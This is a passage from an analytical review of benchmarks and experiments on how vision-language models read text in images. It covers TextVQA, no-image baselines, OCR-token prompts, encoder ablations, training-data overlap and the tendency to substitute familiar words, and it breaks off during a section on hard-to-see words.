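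Liu, Feng and colleagues also ran the images through separate OCR systems and gave the models the resulting text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.3% when it read the images directly, 56.0% with text from a good OCR system, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, and 33.2% with text from an old one, Tesseract. With the original text, it scored 59.1%. For this model, the two-stage method is still slightly better than reading directly from the image, provided the OCR system is good.

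In this condition the model gets the question as typed text, so the remaining 3.1-point loss must come from what the OCR system got wrong or left out, such as the layout of a formula. The researchers take the loss as a sign that models process text in images differently from typed text, but this result doesn't support that conclusion.

After comparing two models, they also argue that models with better text recognition lose less, but the larger set of results does not support this. InternVL3.5-241B scores 907 on OCRBench and loses 13.7 points, while GLM-4.1V-9B scores 823 and loses only 3.1. Finding a short piece of text in a picture and following a long question written in one seem to be partly separate skills, and TextVQA mostly tests the first.

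### Switching off part of the model's vision

A second kind of experiment removes some of the visual information. Some models have several vision encoders that run in parallel. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) switched these off one at a time by replacing their output with zeros. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Cambrian-1, which has four encoders. The text and charts column gives the average score on TextVQA, DocVQA, ChartQA (questions about charts) and OCRBench, and the other column gives the average on four general tests.

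| Encoder switched off | Text and charts (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.08 | 67.47 |
| CLIP | 68.19 | 66.57 |
| SigLIP | 67.96 | 69.29 |
| DINOv2 | 68.74 | 66.68 |
| ConvNeXt | 17.53 | 66.69 |

Without ConvNeXt, the model loses three quarters of its score on text and charts and almost nothing on the general tests, so it still works normally in other respects. Its answers to questions about text had depended on the image, because a model that mostly guessed from the questions would not lose 50 points.

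Resolution is a likely reason ConvNeXt matters so much. In Cambrian-1, Tong and colleagues kept ConvNeXt's features on a 96 × 96 grid, while the other encoders had 24 × 24 grids. ConvNeXt received 27.7% of the model's attention to the encoders on everyday photographs and 44.5% on document pages.

But the experiment doesn't prove that only ConvNeXt carried the text. Wang and colleagues tested another model with four encoders, Eagle-X4 8B Plus, which scores 66.29 on TextVQA. When they replaced the output of all but one encoder with zeros, the score fell to 10.67. When they used the average value of each encoder's output instead of zeros, the score was 65.96. The remaining encoder had supplied nearly everything the model needed, and the drop came from the zeros, which the model had presumably never seen in training. The same may be partly true of Cambrian-1. Repeating the ConvNeXt experiment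 with average values would show how much.

### Photographs that the model has already seen

A model can also do well on a photograph because the photograph was in its training data. By comparing short fingerprints of the images, Tong and colleagues matched 1,122 TextVQA validation items (22.44%) to their own training collection, Cambrian-10M. These items probably involve around 700 different pictures. The same method matched only 9 items (0.18%) to LLaVA-665k, an older and much smaller collection.

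The likely cause is that many datasets reuse Open Images. For example, Qwen3-VL's developers list it among the sources of their data for locating objects.

When a photograph appears in both the training data and the test, how much it helps the model depends on the text paired with it in training. An example that marks a car's position doesn't help the model read the number plate, but a full OCR transcription would include the plate. Only an example with the same question and answer would amount to training on the test. Tong and colleagues encourage others to study the effect of sharing images alone.

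The effect on the total score is probably modest. If a model scored 10 points higher on the matching items than it otherwise would, its overall score would rise by 2.2 points, which is still enough to reorder the leading models. Anyone with the list of matches could estimate the effect by comparing a model's accuracy on those 1,122 items with its accuracy on the other 3,878, as long as the two groups are about equally difficult.

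Outsiders can't run even the first check on closed models, because the companies don't publish their training data. The same is true of some open models, including Qwen3-VL, whose 30 million OCR samples were collected in-house. A developer could have trained directly on the public validation answers, perhaps without noticing. The test set would be safer, but most recent scores are for the validation set.

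## How much can be answered without seeing the image

A model can sometimes answer a TextVQA question without the image, either because it has memorised the answer or because it guesses well from the wording. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking the same questions without the images and scoring the answers as usual. Any score above zero in this no-image test must come from the question, the model's training, or luck.

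Researchers can run the test in two ways. They can train a model on questions and answers alone, so that it learns whatever regularities the dataset contains, and its score then reflects the dataset. Or they can take a finished vision-language model and remove the image only when testing it. That score reflects the particular model and depends partly on whether it guesses. A model that replies that it can't see a picture gets no credit, even if it would have guessed "new york" correctly.

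If a model scores 80% with the images and 10% without them, guessing from the question can explain only about 10 of the 80 points, and perhaps fewer, since the model may have read the text in the images for those questions too. A high no-image score shows that a model can guess the answers, but not that it does so when it has the picture. The no-image test also doesn't detect the word prior or guesses that use the picture without reading its text, such as naming a drink from the colour of the can.

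### Why VQA needed the test

Many answers in the first large VQA dataset, from 2015, were easy to guess. *Making the V in VQA Matter* reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" scored 87%. "Yes" was right so often partly because workers wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

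In the paper's no-image test of the first kind, a model trained on the questions alone scored 48.21% on this dataset. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, scored 60.36% with the images, so the question-only model reached about 80% of the winner's score.

To fix this, the researchers showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers had to pick a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. Workers gave up on 22% of the questions, for instance when they needed a picture of a banana that wasn't yellow. In about 9% of the remaining cases, the new majority answer was the same as the old one. In all the other pairs, a model that doesn't see the images is wrong about at least one photograph.

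The new dataset, VQA 2.0, was harder for every model. On the new pairs, the question-only model's score fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and MCB's fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. After training on the full new dataset, MCB recovered to 59.14% but the question-only model reached only 43.01%, so the advantage of having the images grew from 12 points to 16. A score of 43% without the images is still high, but a model that guesses the more likely answer will often be right about one photograph in each pair.

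### The 2019 baselines for TextVQA

TextVQA does not have paired images. Singh and colleagues instead measured how accurately simple strategies and partial models could answer its questions. The question-only model used LoRRA's question encoder, with all other inputs set to zero, and chose from the 8,000 most common training answers. The image-only model received the image features but not the question. Neither model received OCR tokens.

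| Method | Validation (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the 100 most common answers | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Always "yes" | 4.48 | 2.63 |
| Image only | 6.29 | 5.58 |
| Random OCR token from the image | 7.72 | 9.12 |
| Question only | 8.09 | 8.70 |
| OCR token that occurs most often in the image | 9.76 | 11.60 |

(The text of the paper gives 4.48% as a test score, but the table lists it under validation.)

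Singh and colleagues concluded that the dataset "does not have significant biases" towards particular images or questions. Comparison with earlier datasets supports this. The question-only model earned 80% of the best model's score on the first VQA dataset and 73% on VQA 2.0. On TextVQA it earned 30% of LoRRA's score and less than 10% of the human score. The question-only model also did slightly worse on TextVQA than a program that ignores the question and repeats whichever word Rosetta found most often in the picture.

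TextVQA questions are hard to answer without seeing the image, mainly because the answers are so varied. Knowing that a question asks for an author, for example, still leaves thousands of possible answers.

The 2019 models got a larger share of their scores from guessing when they could not read the text in the image. Pythia, given the image and the question but no OCR tokens, scored 13.04%, and the question-only model reached 62% of that score. Pythia's extra five points presumably came from recognising objects and perhaps a few familiar words.

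The question-only model was also weak at guessing by current standards. It was trained on 34,602 questions, whereas a current language model is trained on a large share of the web, including text about which companies make which products. Most adults would guess "crayola" for the question about the brand of the crayons, and "intel" for the one about the processor brand, without seeing the photographs. A current model's score without the images would depend on how many TextVQA questions can be guessed in this way, which the 2019 baseline doesn't show.

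### Cambrian-1 and the claim of a strong language bias

Tong and colleagues ran a no-image test on newer models in 2024 and got a very different result. They trained 23 models that combined the same language model with different vision encoders. They compared the models' average scores with and without the images, and the score expected from random guessing.

On four benchmarks, including AI2D's science diagrams, removing the images changed the average score by less than 5 points. On TextVQA and GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes, models still scored nearly 40 points above random guessing without the images. Tong and colleagues said this implied "a strong language bias in these benchmarks".

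TextVQA is not multiple-choice, so random guessing scores almost zero. A gap of nearly 40 points over random guessing therefore means a no-image score of nearly 40%, about five times what Singh and colleagues found. If this score comes from the question prior, almost half of a good model's TextVQA score could come from guessing without the image.

The inference looks reasonable for GQA, which includes questions like "Is it overcast?" that have few possible answers. But the TextVQA prompt that Tong and colleagues list, unlike the GQA prompt, follows the question with a line headed "Reference OCR tokens" and the words that an OCR system found in the photograph. If the researchers switched off the vision encoder and left the prompt unchanged, the model still had those words. The researchers don't mention removing the tokens in their description of the test or in the appendix that lists the prompts.

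In that case the test measured how well a language model can pick the answer from a list of words, not the question prior. Picking from such a list is a large part of what LoRRA and M4C did. M4C scored 39.40% on the validation set with Rosetta's tokens, close to what Tong and colleagues got without images.

It also seems unlikely that any model could guess 40% of the answers from the questions alone. A system that can give only the 8,000 most common training answers can score at most 48.46%. Answers outside that list are mostly rare names and numbers that are almost impossible to guess. To reach 40%, a model would have to guess the exact answer to about four fifths of the questions that the list covers.

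The detailed results in Cambrian-1 support the same conclusion. This table shows six of the models. CLIP and SigLIP are encoders that learned from images paired with text. DINOv2, MAE and I-JEPA learned from images alone, and MiDaS learned to estimate depth. The prompts for OCRBench, DocVQA and GQA contain no OCR tokens.

| Encoder | OCRBench (%) | DocVQA (%) | TextVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
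| SigLIP | 40.8 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| CLIP | 40.2 | 35.2 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| DINOv2 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 44.9 | 62.6 |
| MAE | 3.1 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 58.8 |
| I-JEPA | 3.0 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 59.4 |
| MiDaS | 2.8 | 11.2 | 43.5 | 56.1 |

The last four models could see, since they scored not far behind the others on GQA, but they could hardly read, scoring only about 3% on OCRBench. They still scored about 45% on TextVQA, within two points of each other, although their encoders learned from very different tasks. They must have earned most of that score without reading the text in the images.

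The TextVQA column alone can't show whether these models' answers came from the OCR tokens or the question prior, because either would give a similar floor. The OCRBench column helps separate the two explanations, because some of its questions come from TextVQA and its scoring is looser. If the wording were enough to answer 40% of such questions, a total of 3% on OCRBench would be very hard to explain. The models that couldn't read also scored low on DocVQA, at about 11%, but this evidence is less direct because DocVQA's questions are about documents.

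The tokens are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the 40 points. Rerunning the same 23 models without images or tokens would show whether this is right. Until someone does, the result is poor evidence that TextVQA has a strong language bias.

### How OCR tokens got into the prompt

LoRRA and M4C received OCR tokens because they had no other way to read. Vision-language models can read from the pixels, but some early evaluations gave them the tokens as well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Cobra* that their TextVQA prompt, which gives the question and then the reference OCR tokens, follows the evaluations of two early open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The prompt in Cambrian-1 has the same form.

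The OCR tokens compensated for the low image resolution of models of that generation. LLaVA v1.5 shrinks every photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, which makes much of the small text illegible before the image reaches the encoder. The OCR system read the text from a separate copy that had not been shrunk this way.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much OCR tokens contribute by running their model, Cobra, on TextVQA without the tokens, with them after the question, and with them before it. Cobra uses a language model called Mamba instead of the usual transformer. A transformer can compare each token directly with every earlier one, while Mamba processes the sequence in order and carries forward a running state of fixed size, which makes it much faster on long inputs.

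| Model | No OCR tokens (%) | Tokens after the question (%) | Tokens before the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.5 | 46.1 | 58.2 | not reported |
| Cobra-3.5B | 47.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |
| Cobra-8B | 50.7 | 43.0 | 59.5 |

LLaVA v1.5 scored 58.2% with OCR tokens and 46.1% without them, so the tokens added 12.1 points, about a fifth of its score. If models could really get 40% from the question alone, as the Cambrian-1 result suggests, the image would have added only about 6 points to LLaVA's score without tokens.

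Cobra scored lower with the tokens in LLaVA's format than with no tokens. Moving them in front of the question raised the score by 15.2 points for Cobra-3.5B and 16.5 for Cobra-8B, and by at least 10 points for all seven versions of Cobra that the researchers tried. For the two models in the table, part of this gain came from undoing the harm caused by the bad order, so the gain over using no tokens is a better measure of how much the tokens help. That gain was 10.3 points for Cobra-3.5B and 8.8 for Cobra-8B.

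Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to Mamba's recurrent design. The order may matter because, when the tokens come last, the running state has to carry the question past a list of mostly irrelevant words before the answer begins. They did not test this directly, and they give no score for LLaVA with the tokens first, so it is unclear whether the order affects a transformer as much.

The comparison between Cobra-3.5B and LLaVA v1.5 depends heavily on the prompt. The paper's main table has both models at 58.2%, each with a different prompt order. Without OCR tokens in the prompt, Cobra leads by 1.8 points. When both models use LLaVA's prompt, Cobra trails by 15.2 points. All three comparisons are valid, but only the one without OCR tokens tests reading from the image. A TextVQA score from this period is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the prompt.

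### When the accompanying text is wrong

OCR lists contain mistakes. The example prompt in Cambrian-1 pairs the question "what is the time?" with the tokens "N", "u" and "g0". When a model gets both a photograph and a list and they disagree, its answer depends on which one it relies on.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this decision in ten vision-language models, using written descriptions instead of OCR tokens. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a short description supporting the right answer and a similar one supporting a wrong answer. The third text was an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The models received the image, one of these texts and a warning that the text might contain errors. The test used 1,000 questions each from VQA 2.0, DocVQA and the mathematics benchmark MathVista, and 2,500 web pages whose brand the model had to identify. It did not include TextVQA.

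The table shows what a wrong description did to four of the models.

| Model | VQA 2.0, image only (%) | VQA 2.0, wrong text added (%) | DocVQA, image only (%) | DocVQA, wrong text added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 28.69 | 53.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 50.79 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 70.75 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 68.17 | 87.0 | 84.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost 51 points on VQA 2.0, while GPT-4o lost 8 and Claude Sonnet lost nothing. To separate trust in the text from ordinary mistakes, Deng and colleagues took the questions for which a model's answer from the text alone differed from its answer from the image alone. They then recorded which of the two the model gave when it had both:

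text preference ratio = p(text) / (p(text) + p(image))

Here p(text) is the share of these questions on which the model kept its text answer, and p(image) is the share on which it kept its image answer. When the descriptions were wrong, the ratio on VQA 2.0 was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet.

Telling the models to focus on the image helped only a little, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score when the accompanying text was wrong from 28.69% to 34.27%. Further training on 1,000 examples with a mix of correct, wrong and irrelevant text raised it to 71.25%, while the score on ordinary questions fell by only two points. The models' tendency to rely on the text therefore seems to come more from their training data than from an inability to see the image.

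These results probably overstate the harm that OCR errors would do. GPT-4o wrote the wrong descriptions to be plausible and to answer the question, whereas an OCR system's mistakes are usually missing words or strings such as "g0". The irrelevant Wikipedia passages made almost no difference to LLaVA-NeXT-7B (79.43% against 79.45%). An OCR error is most dangerous when it looks like a valid answer, such as a price with one digit misread. A model that favors the supplied text over the image would then copy the wrong price even if it could read the right one in the photograph.

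An entry to a 2026 contest on exam questions provides more direct evidence. Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, tested models on 1,117 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Each question was a picture containing the question text, the answer options and often a diagram or table. They ran a commercial OCR service on the pictures, added the transcript to the prompt and told the models to treat it only as supporting evidence.

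With the transcript, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 57.74% to 51.03% and Qwen3.6-27B from 68.22% to 55.42%. The comparison for the smaller model is safer, because the 68.22% comes from a modified version of Qwen3.6-27B and it is unclear from the entry for the OCR run whether it used the same version. Basem and Christlein blame the transcripts, which repeated fragments, broke up formulas and put text in the wrong order. They think this distracted from text the models had already read correctly.

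The quality of the transcript probably matters a lot. In VISTA-Bench, text from a good OCR system helped Qwen3-VL-8B, while text from an old one hurt it. Exam pages also have more complicated layouts than most signs and labels. But the result suggests that OCR tokens may no longer help on TextVQA, and could even lower the scores of models that read better than the OCR system.

### A 2026 benchmark with the images removed

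Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, ran a no-image test on more recent models, using images from many benchmarks. They took 540 images from 21 public datasets and kept the original question for each one. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions per image, each from different source material:

- **Question-Guided:** the image and the original question, which Gemini rewrote to be harder.
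- **Subquestion-Guided:** a set of simpler questions about what is visible, which Gemini produced all at once and then merged.
- **Multi-Signal:** the original question plus simpler questions that came one at a time from a conversation about the image.
- **Vision-Grounded:** the image alone.

Since the picture stays the same, a change in score between these versions must come from the question. Questions with less connection to existing text were meant to give a model less to guess from. The language model Qwen3-14B judged whether each answer matched the reference.

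All eleven models did best on the original questions and worst on the Vision-Grounded ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, and GPT-5 mini from 61.1% to 33.3%. The researchers then removed the images for six of the open models.

| Model | Original question, with image (%) | Original question, no image (%) | Vision-Grounded, with image (%) | Vision-Grounded, no image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
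| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The models scored 40 to 69% on the original questions with the image and 5 to 9% without it. On the other three sets of new questions, no model scored above 9.4% without the image.

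Singla and colleagues' no-image results suggest that these models can't gain much from the wording of a question or from memorised knowledge, although the paper is presented as a measurement of how far models rely on them. Qwen3.5-9B lost 27 points between the original and the Vision-Grounded questions, but without the image it could guess at most 8.7% of the original answers. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause, and the simplest explanation is that the new questions are harder. Claude rated the original questions 2.50 out of 5 for difficulty on average and the Vision-Grounded ones 4.07.

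The same doubt applies to their attempt to train a model not to guess from the wording. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with rewards for correct and properly formatted answers, and its score on 200 questions from other sources rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. Better reasoning or neater formatting could have produced that gain even if the model had never guessed this way.

The no-image results are limited evidence about TextVQA, because only 72 of the 540 images are in the OCR category, and these come from TextVQA, DocVQA and a set of infographics. The paper does not break down the no-image scores by category. A score of 8.7% on 540 questions is about 47 correct answers. Most of these could be from the 72 OCR images, though that is unlikely because names and numbers are hard to guess.

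The scores are also surprisingly low for such a mixture. Some of the images come from multiple-choice benchmarks such as AI2D and ScienceQA, where guessing randomly among four options would be right 25% of the time. Tong and colleagues found that their models did almost as well on AI2D without the images as with them. Perhaps Singla and colleagues asked the questions without the options, or the models often replied that there was no image. If the models refused to guess, the test underestimates how well they could have guessed.

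The paper does not include a no-image run for any of the commercial models, which the researchers attribute to cost. Larger models know more, so they may be better at guessing without the image. Gemini also wrote the answers to its own questions, and human reviewers changed 42.8% of them in the Vision-Grounded set and between 11.7% and 21.9% in the other sets. These corrections make the scoring more reliable, but Gemini made so many errors that some probably remain. This is less of a problem for the original questions, whose answers came from the source datasets.

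Some of the with-image scores are also inconsistent. Averaging Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in the six categories, weighted by the number of images, gives 47.6% on the Vision-Grounded questions, but the main table gives 31.6%. The other commercial models and the two Qwen models show similar gaps, while the figures for the other five open models match. The paper also says open models scored 10 to 16% on these questions, although Qwen3.5-9B's 42.0% is the highest score of all eleven models. The main result of the no-image test still holds, because every model lost most of its score without the image.

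### A direct test on TextVQA

The most direct test would be to give a current model all 5,000 validation questions without the images or OCR tokens. Testers would have to tell the model that there is no picture and ask it to guess in a word or two. None of the studies above ran this test, unless Tong and colleagues removed the OCR tokens.

The evidence suggests that a current model would score roughly 10% on TextVQA without the image. The 2019 question-only model scored 8.09%, and the models Singla and colleagues tested scored 5 to 9% on a more general set of questions. A current model has learned more than the 2019 one, which could raise its score, but it has not necessarily learned this dataset's common answers.

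*Words or Vision* gives an idea of the net result of these two effects on VQA 2.0. To check their materials, Deng and colleagues asked three models the VQA 2.0 questions with no image and only an unrelated Wikipedia passage. GPT-4o scored 18.67%, Claude Sonnet 24.39% and the open model Molmo-7B-D 35.40%. All three scored below the question-only model trained on the dataset, a far simpler network that reached 43.01%. Caution probably explains part of the difference, since a model that answers "I don't know" gets no credit. The samples also differ, but there is no sign here that newer models are much better at guessing answers to a familiar benchmark.

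If a model scored 85% on TextVQA with the images and about 10% without them, guessing from the question alone could explain only a small part of its success. A score near 40% without the images would show that Tong and colleagues were right about the dataset. A run with the OCR tokens but no image would show how much of their result came from the tokens.

The same test could expose training on the validation answers. Most TextVQA questions are worded uniquely, so a model that has memorised the answers could often recall them from the question alone. A developer would have reason to suspect this if one model scored 30% without the images and others of similar size scored 10%, especially if the higher-scoring model gave answers such as "cu58 ckk" that nobody could guess.

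## What models do with altered or meaningless text

Researchers test for the word prior by changing the text in the picture. Liu and colleagues did this with the "MMOTEL" sign, which models read as "MOTEL". In another photograph, they changed "PULL" to "PULLa", and the models still answered "PULL".

A model that reads all five letters of the original motel sign gives the same answer as one that recognises three and guesses the rest. The edited sign distinguishes the two, because a model can't guess the extra "M" from its knowledge of English. Random letters such as "qUtjpy" are a stricter test because they don't resemble any word. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of ancient Greek editions, uses the same idea.

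A model can fail such a test for reasons other than the word prior. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered single words in documents and sorted a model's answers by whether it copied the altered letters, restored the original word, or wrote something else. Only restoring the original word is a clear sign of the word prior. In 3.8 to 4.0% of cases the model wrote something else, usually a prominent word from another part of the page. In an audiobook listing about the keto diet, for example, it read the altered word "health" as "keto". It gave the same answer for all three kinds of alteration, so it probably wasn't using the letters. A plain accuracy score does not distinguish such errors from restored words.

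### TextHalu-Bench

In 2025, Liu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. Its 1,730 samples come from seven public datasets, which include street signs, number plates, text filmed from moving cars and markings on industrial parts. The researchers looked for text that is hard to guess, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words, but kept some ordinary words. They also favoured pictures with partly hidden text, low contrast or unusual fonts.

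The benchmark has two tasks. In the spotting task, a model lists all the text in the picture, and each word must match exactly except for capitalization. In the understanding task, it answers a multiple-choice question about the text. The wrong options include strings that look similar, related words, and words from elsewhere in the same picture.

The score is the average F1 over both tasks. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that the model gave:

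F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a photograph shows "MMOTEL" and "OPEN" and the model lists "MOTEL" and "OPEN", both P and R are 1/2, so F1 is 0.5.

In these 2025 results, people scored 96.8, which shows that the text is legible. GPT-4o scored 45.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 48.3.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the word prior. The samples mix meaningful and meaningless text, but the researchers report only one overall score for each model, and there is no unaltered version of each picture for comparison. A model could fail on a number plate because the plate is in shadow. The example prompt for the spotting task may also lower scores, since it tells the model to answer "in only words you recognize", which could lead a model to leave out strings that are not words.

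Liu and colleagues argue that TextVQA and ST-VQA may overstate how well models read, because the text in them is mostly clear, meaningful words and a model can often answer correctly from what it knows about language. As evidence, they chart the share of meaningless answers in each benchmark, which is higher in TextHalu-Bench. The argument is reasonable, although TextVQA also contains number plates, times and prices, where knowing common words doesn't help.

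TextVQA still seems to rank models sensibly. For twelve of the thirteen models in the paper's main table, the rank correlation between TextVQA and TextHalu-Bench scores is about 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). The calculation excludes LLaVA-OneVision because its scores on TextHalu-Bench and ST-VQA are identical to those of LLaVA-1.5, probably through a copying error. So models that do well on TextVQA mostly do well on text that is hard to guess, even if their TextVQA scores make them look closer to human readers than they are.

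### Pages of random letters

Liang, Ying and colleagues (January 2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, compared ordinary and meaningless text under much tighter control. They examined DeepSeek-OCR, which turns a page into a small number of visual tokens and then writes the text back out. Its developers had reported 97% precision even when the text had nearly ten times as many tokens as the picture. Liang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek-OCR's language model was filling in what the visual tokens had lost.

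They took the text of 112 English pages and rendered it as clean images. Then they made altered versions of three kinds:

- **Absurd words.** They replaced key words with others that look plausible but make no sense in the sentence, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker".
- **Scrambled words.** They mixed up letters in 5% or 10% of the words, so that "already" became "ayreadl".
- **Random letters.** They replaced the whole text with strings of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed upper and lower case.

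DeepSeek-OCR has several modes that use different numbers of visual tokens. The table shows its precision in three of them, ordered from fewest tokens to most. The scrambled column shows precision on pages where 10% of the words had their letters fully shuffled.

| Mode | Ordinary text (%) | Absurd words (%) | Scrambled words (%) | Random letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 19.8 |
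| Small | 95.2 | 91.6 | 86.6 | 42.1 |
| Base | 97.9 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 61.7 |

With more visual tokens, the model depended less on the text making sense. Absurd words lowered its score by 11 points in tiny mode and by less than 1 in base mode. The errors that Liang and colleagues show are typical of a bias toward familiar words. The model read "ayreadl" as "already", "Squeaker" as "Square", and "eepetadr", a scrambled form of "repeated", as "expected".

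The scrambled pages also give a rough idea of how often this happened. If precision counts whole words, a model that misread every scrambled word and nothing else would lose about 10 points. Base mode lost about 4, so it must have copied many of the scrambled words correctly. Tiny mode lost more than 11, so the scrambling probably made it misread neighbouring words too.

Liang and colleagues then tested other systems on the ordinary and random pages. PaddleOCR-v5 is a conventional OCR system, which finds the lines of text and recognises them without a large language model. The other systems in this table write the text directly from the image.

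| System | Ordinary text (%) | Random letters (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, tiny | 88.0 | 19.8 | 68.2 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8 | 38.0 | 59.8 |
| Nougat | 96.8 | 37.9 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, small | 95.2 | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1 | 46.9 | 51.2 |
| dots.ocr | 97.4 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| GOT-OCR | 98.0 | 57.7 | 40.3 |
| SmolDocling | 94.3 | 56.8 | 37.5 |
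| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4 | 80.0 | 17.4 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 4.9 |

PaddleOCR-v5 was slightly worse than most of the other systems on ordinary pages but far better than nearly all of them on random letters. MinerU, the other conventional system in the study, scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated each page as a single box, so it is not a useful comparison.

Liang and colleagues describe the problem as common to all the systems that write directly from the image, but the size of the loss varies widely. Six of these results show a loss of 51 to 68 points, while MonkeyOCR-3B lost only 17. The general design therefore can't fully explain the loss, and training data and resolution probably matter too.

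They also conclude that language knowledge inflated DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy by 60 to 80% and that most of it came from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". This goes too far, because nobody could guess an unknown page of a thousand tokens with 86% precision, so the model must have taken most of the information from the image. A better description is that the visual tokens often carried enough detail to choose between known words but not enough to spell an unknown string, which would let a model read ordinary text well but random letters badly.

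The strongest general-purpose model in this study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, dates from 2025. Liang and colleagues did not test any of the closed frontier models on random letters, so their figures don't show how well the best models of 2026 would handle such text.

### Teaching the encoder to keep the strokes

If the visual tokens lose detail, one remedy is to train the encoder to keep it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MonkeyOCRv2*, tried this with an encoder for documents. Like other such encoders, it learned by helping a text decoder write out the text in an image. But a decoder that knows the language can often get a word right from half of its letters, so this training gives the encoder little reason to preserve the rest. The researchers added a second decoder, which had to redraw the original image from the same visual tokens. The training error for the redrawn image is the average squared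 difference between its pixels and the original's:

L(pix) = (1 / 3HW) × ‖Î − I‖²

Here, I is the original image, Î is the redrawn one, H and W are the height and width in pixels, and 3 is the number of colour channels. The encoder learned to reduce the sum of this error and the ordinary text error. Redrawing a letter requires all of its strokes, even when the word is easy to guess.

The researchers tested a complete document-reading model built on the encoder, with and without the redrawing objective. They gave it ordinary text and text with shuffled characters, and lowered the resolution in steps from 1,288 to 448. At the highest resolution, both versions read the shuffled text with 99.7% accuracy. These are the results at the lowest:

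| Training | Ordinary text (%) | Shuffled text (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 84.7 | 55.4 | 29.3 |
| Text and redrawing | 87.4 | 72.1 | 15.3 |

Redrawing added 16.7 points on shuffled text but only 2.7 on ordinary text, where the language model could already make up for much of the missing detail. This nearly halved the gap between the two, but only at the lowest resolution. There was no gap on sharp images.

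Other models showed the same pattern in this July 2026 study. The gap for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a vision-language model, grew from 3.6 points at full resolution to 31.0 at the lowest. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on shuffled text fell by 51.8 points over the same range.

### Strengthening the language component

Redrawing improved what the language model received from the image, while an experiment with a small model called nanoVLM strengthened the language model itself. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) noted that a language model loses some of its general language ability when developers train it further on pictures. To restore that ability, they used the original text-only model as a teacher. The vision-language model learned to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

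They used the teacher only on training data that depends mainly on language. For data about documents and text in images, including TextVQA, the model learned from the correct answers alone. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on the same data for the same number of steps without a teacher.

The teacher improved results on science questions and commonsense reasoning, but the model's OCRBench score fell from 0.726 to about 0.60. Irawan and colleagues looked at 172 questions that only the model without the teacher answered correctly. In some, the model with the teacher had turned a meaningless string into a word, such as "PEAEC" into "peace". In others, it had copied a value from the wrong field of a form, or paraphrased by rounding a number or shortening a name.

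This is fairly direct evidence for the word prior, because the two models saw the same pictures through the same fixed encoder and differed only in how the language model was trained. The effect on single words was small, however. On the part of OCRBench that tests basic text recognition, the model with the teacher scored only 4 points lower, out of 150, than the model without it. Most of the overall loss came from forms and receipts, where several plausible answers are close together.

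When the researchers applied the teacher to all the data, including documents, the OCRBench score fell much further, to 0.452. So the model read worse the more it learned to imitate a text-only model. Each of these results comes from a single training run of a 460-million-parameter model, and much larger models may behave differently.

### Real words that only people can read

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models did very badly on common words that were hard to see, even though the word prior should help with such text. They split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green, so "hardware" became a red "hard" over a green "ware". They also cut up the characters of 100 Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together.

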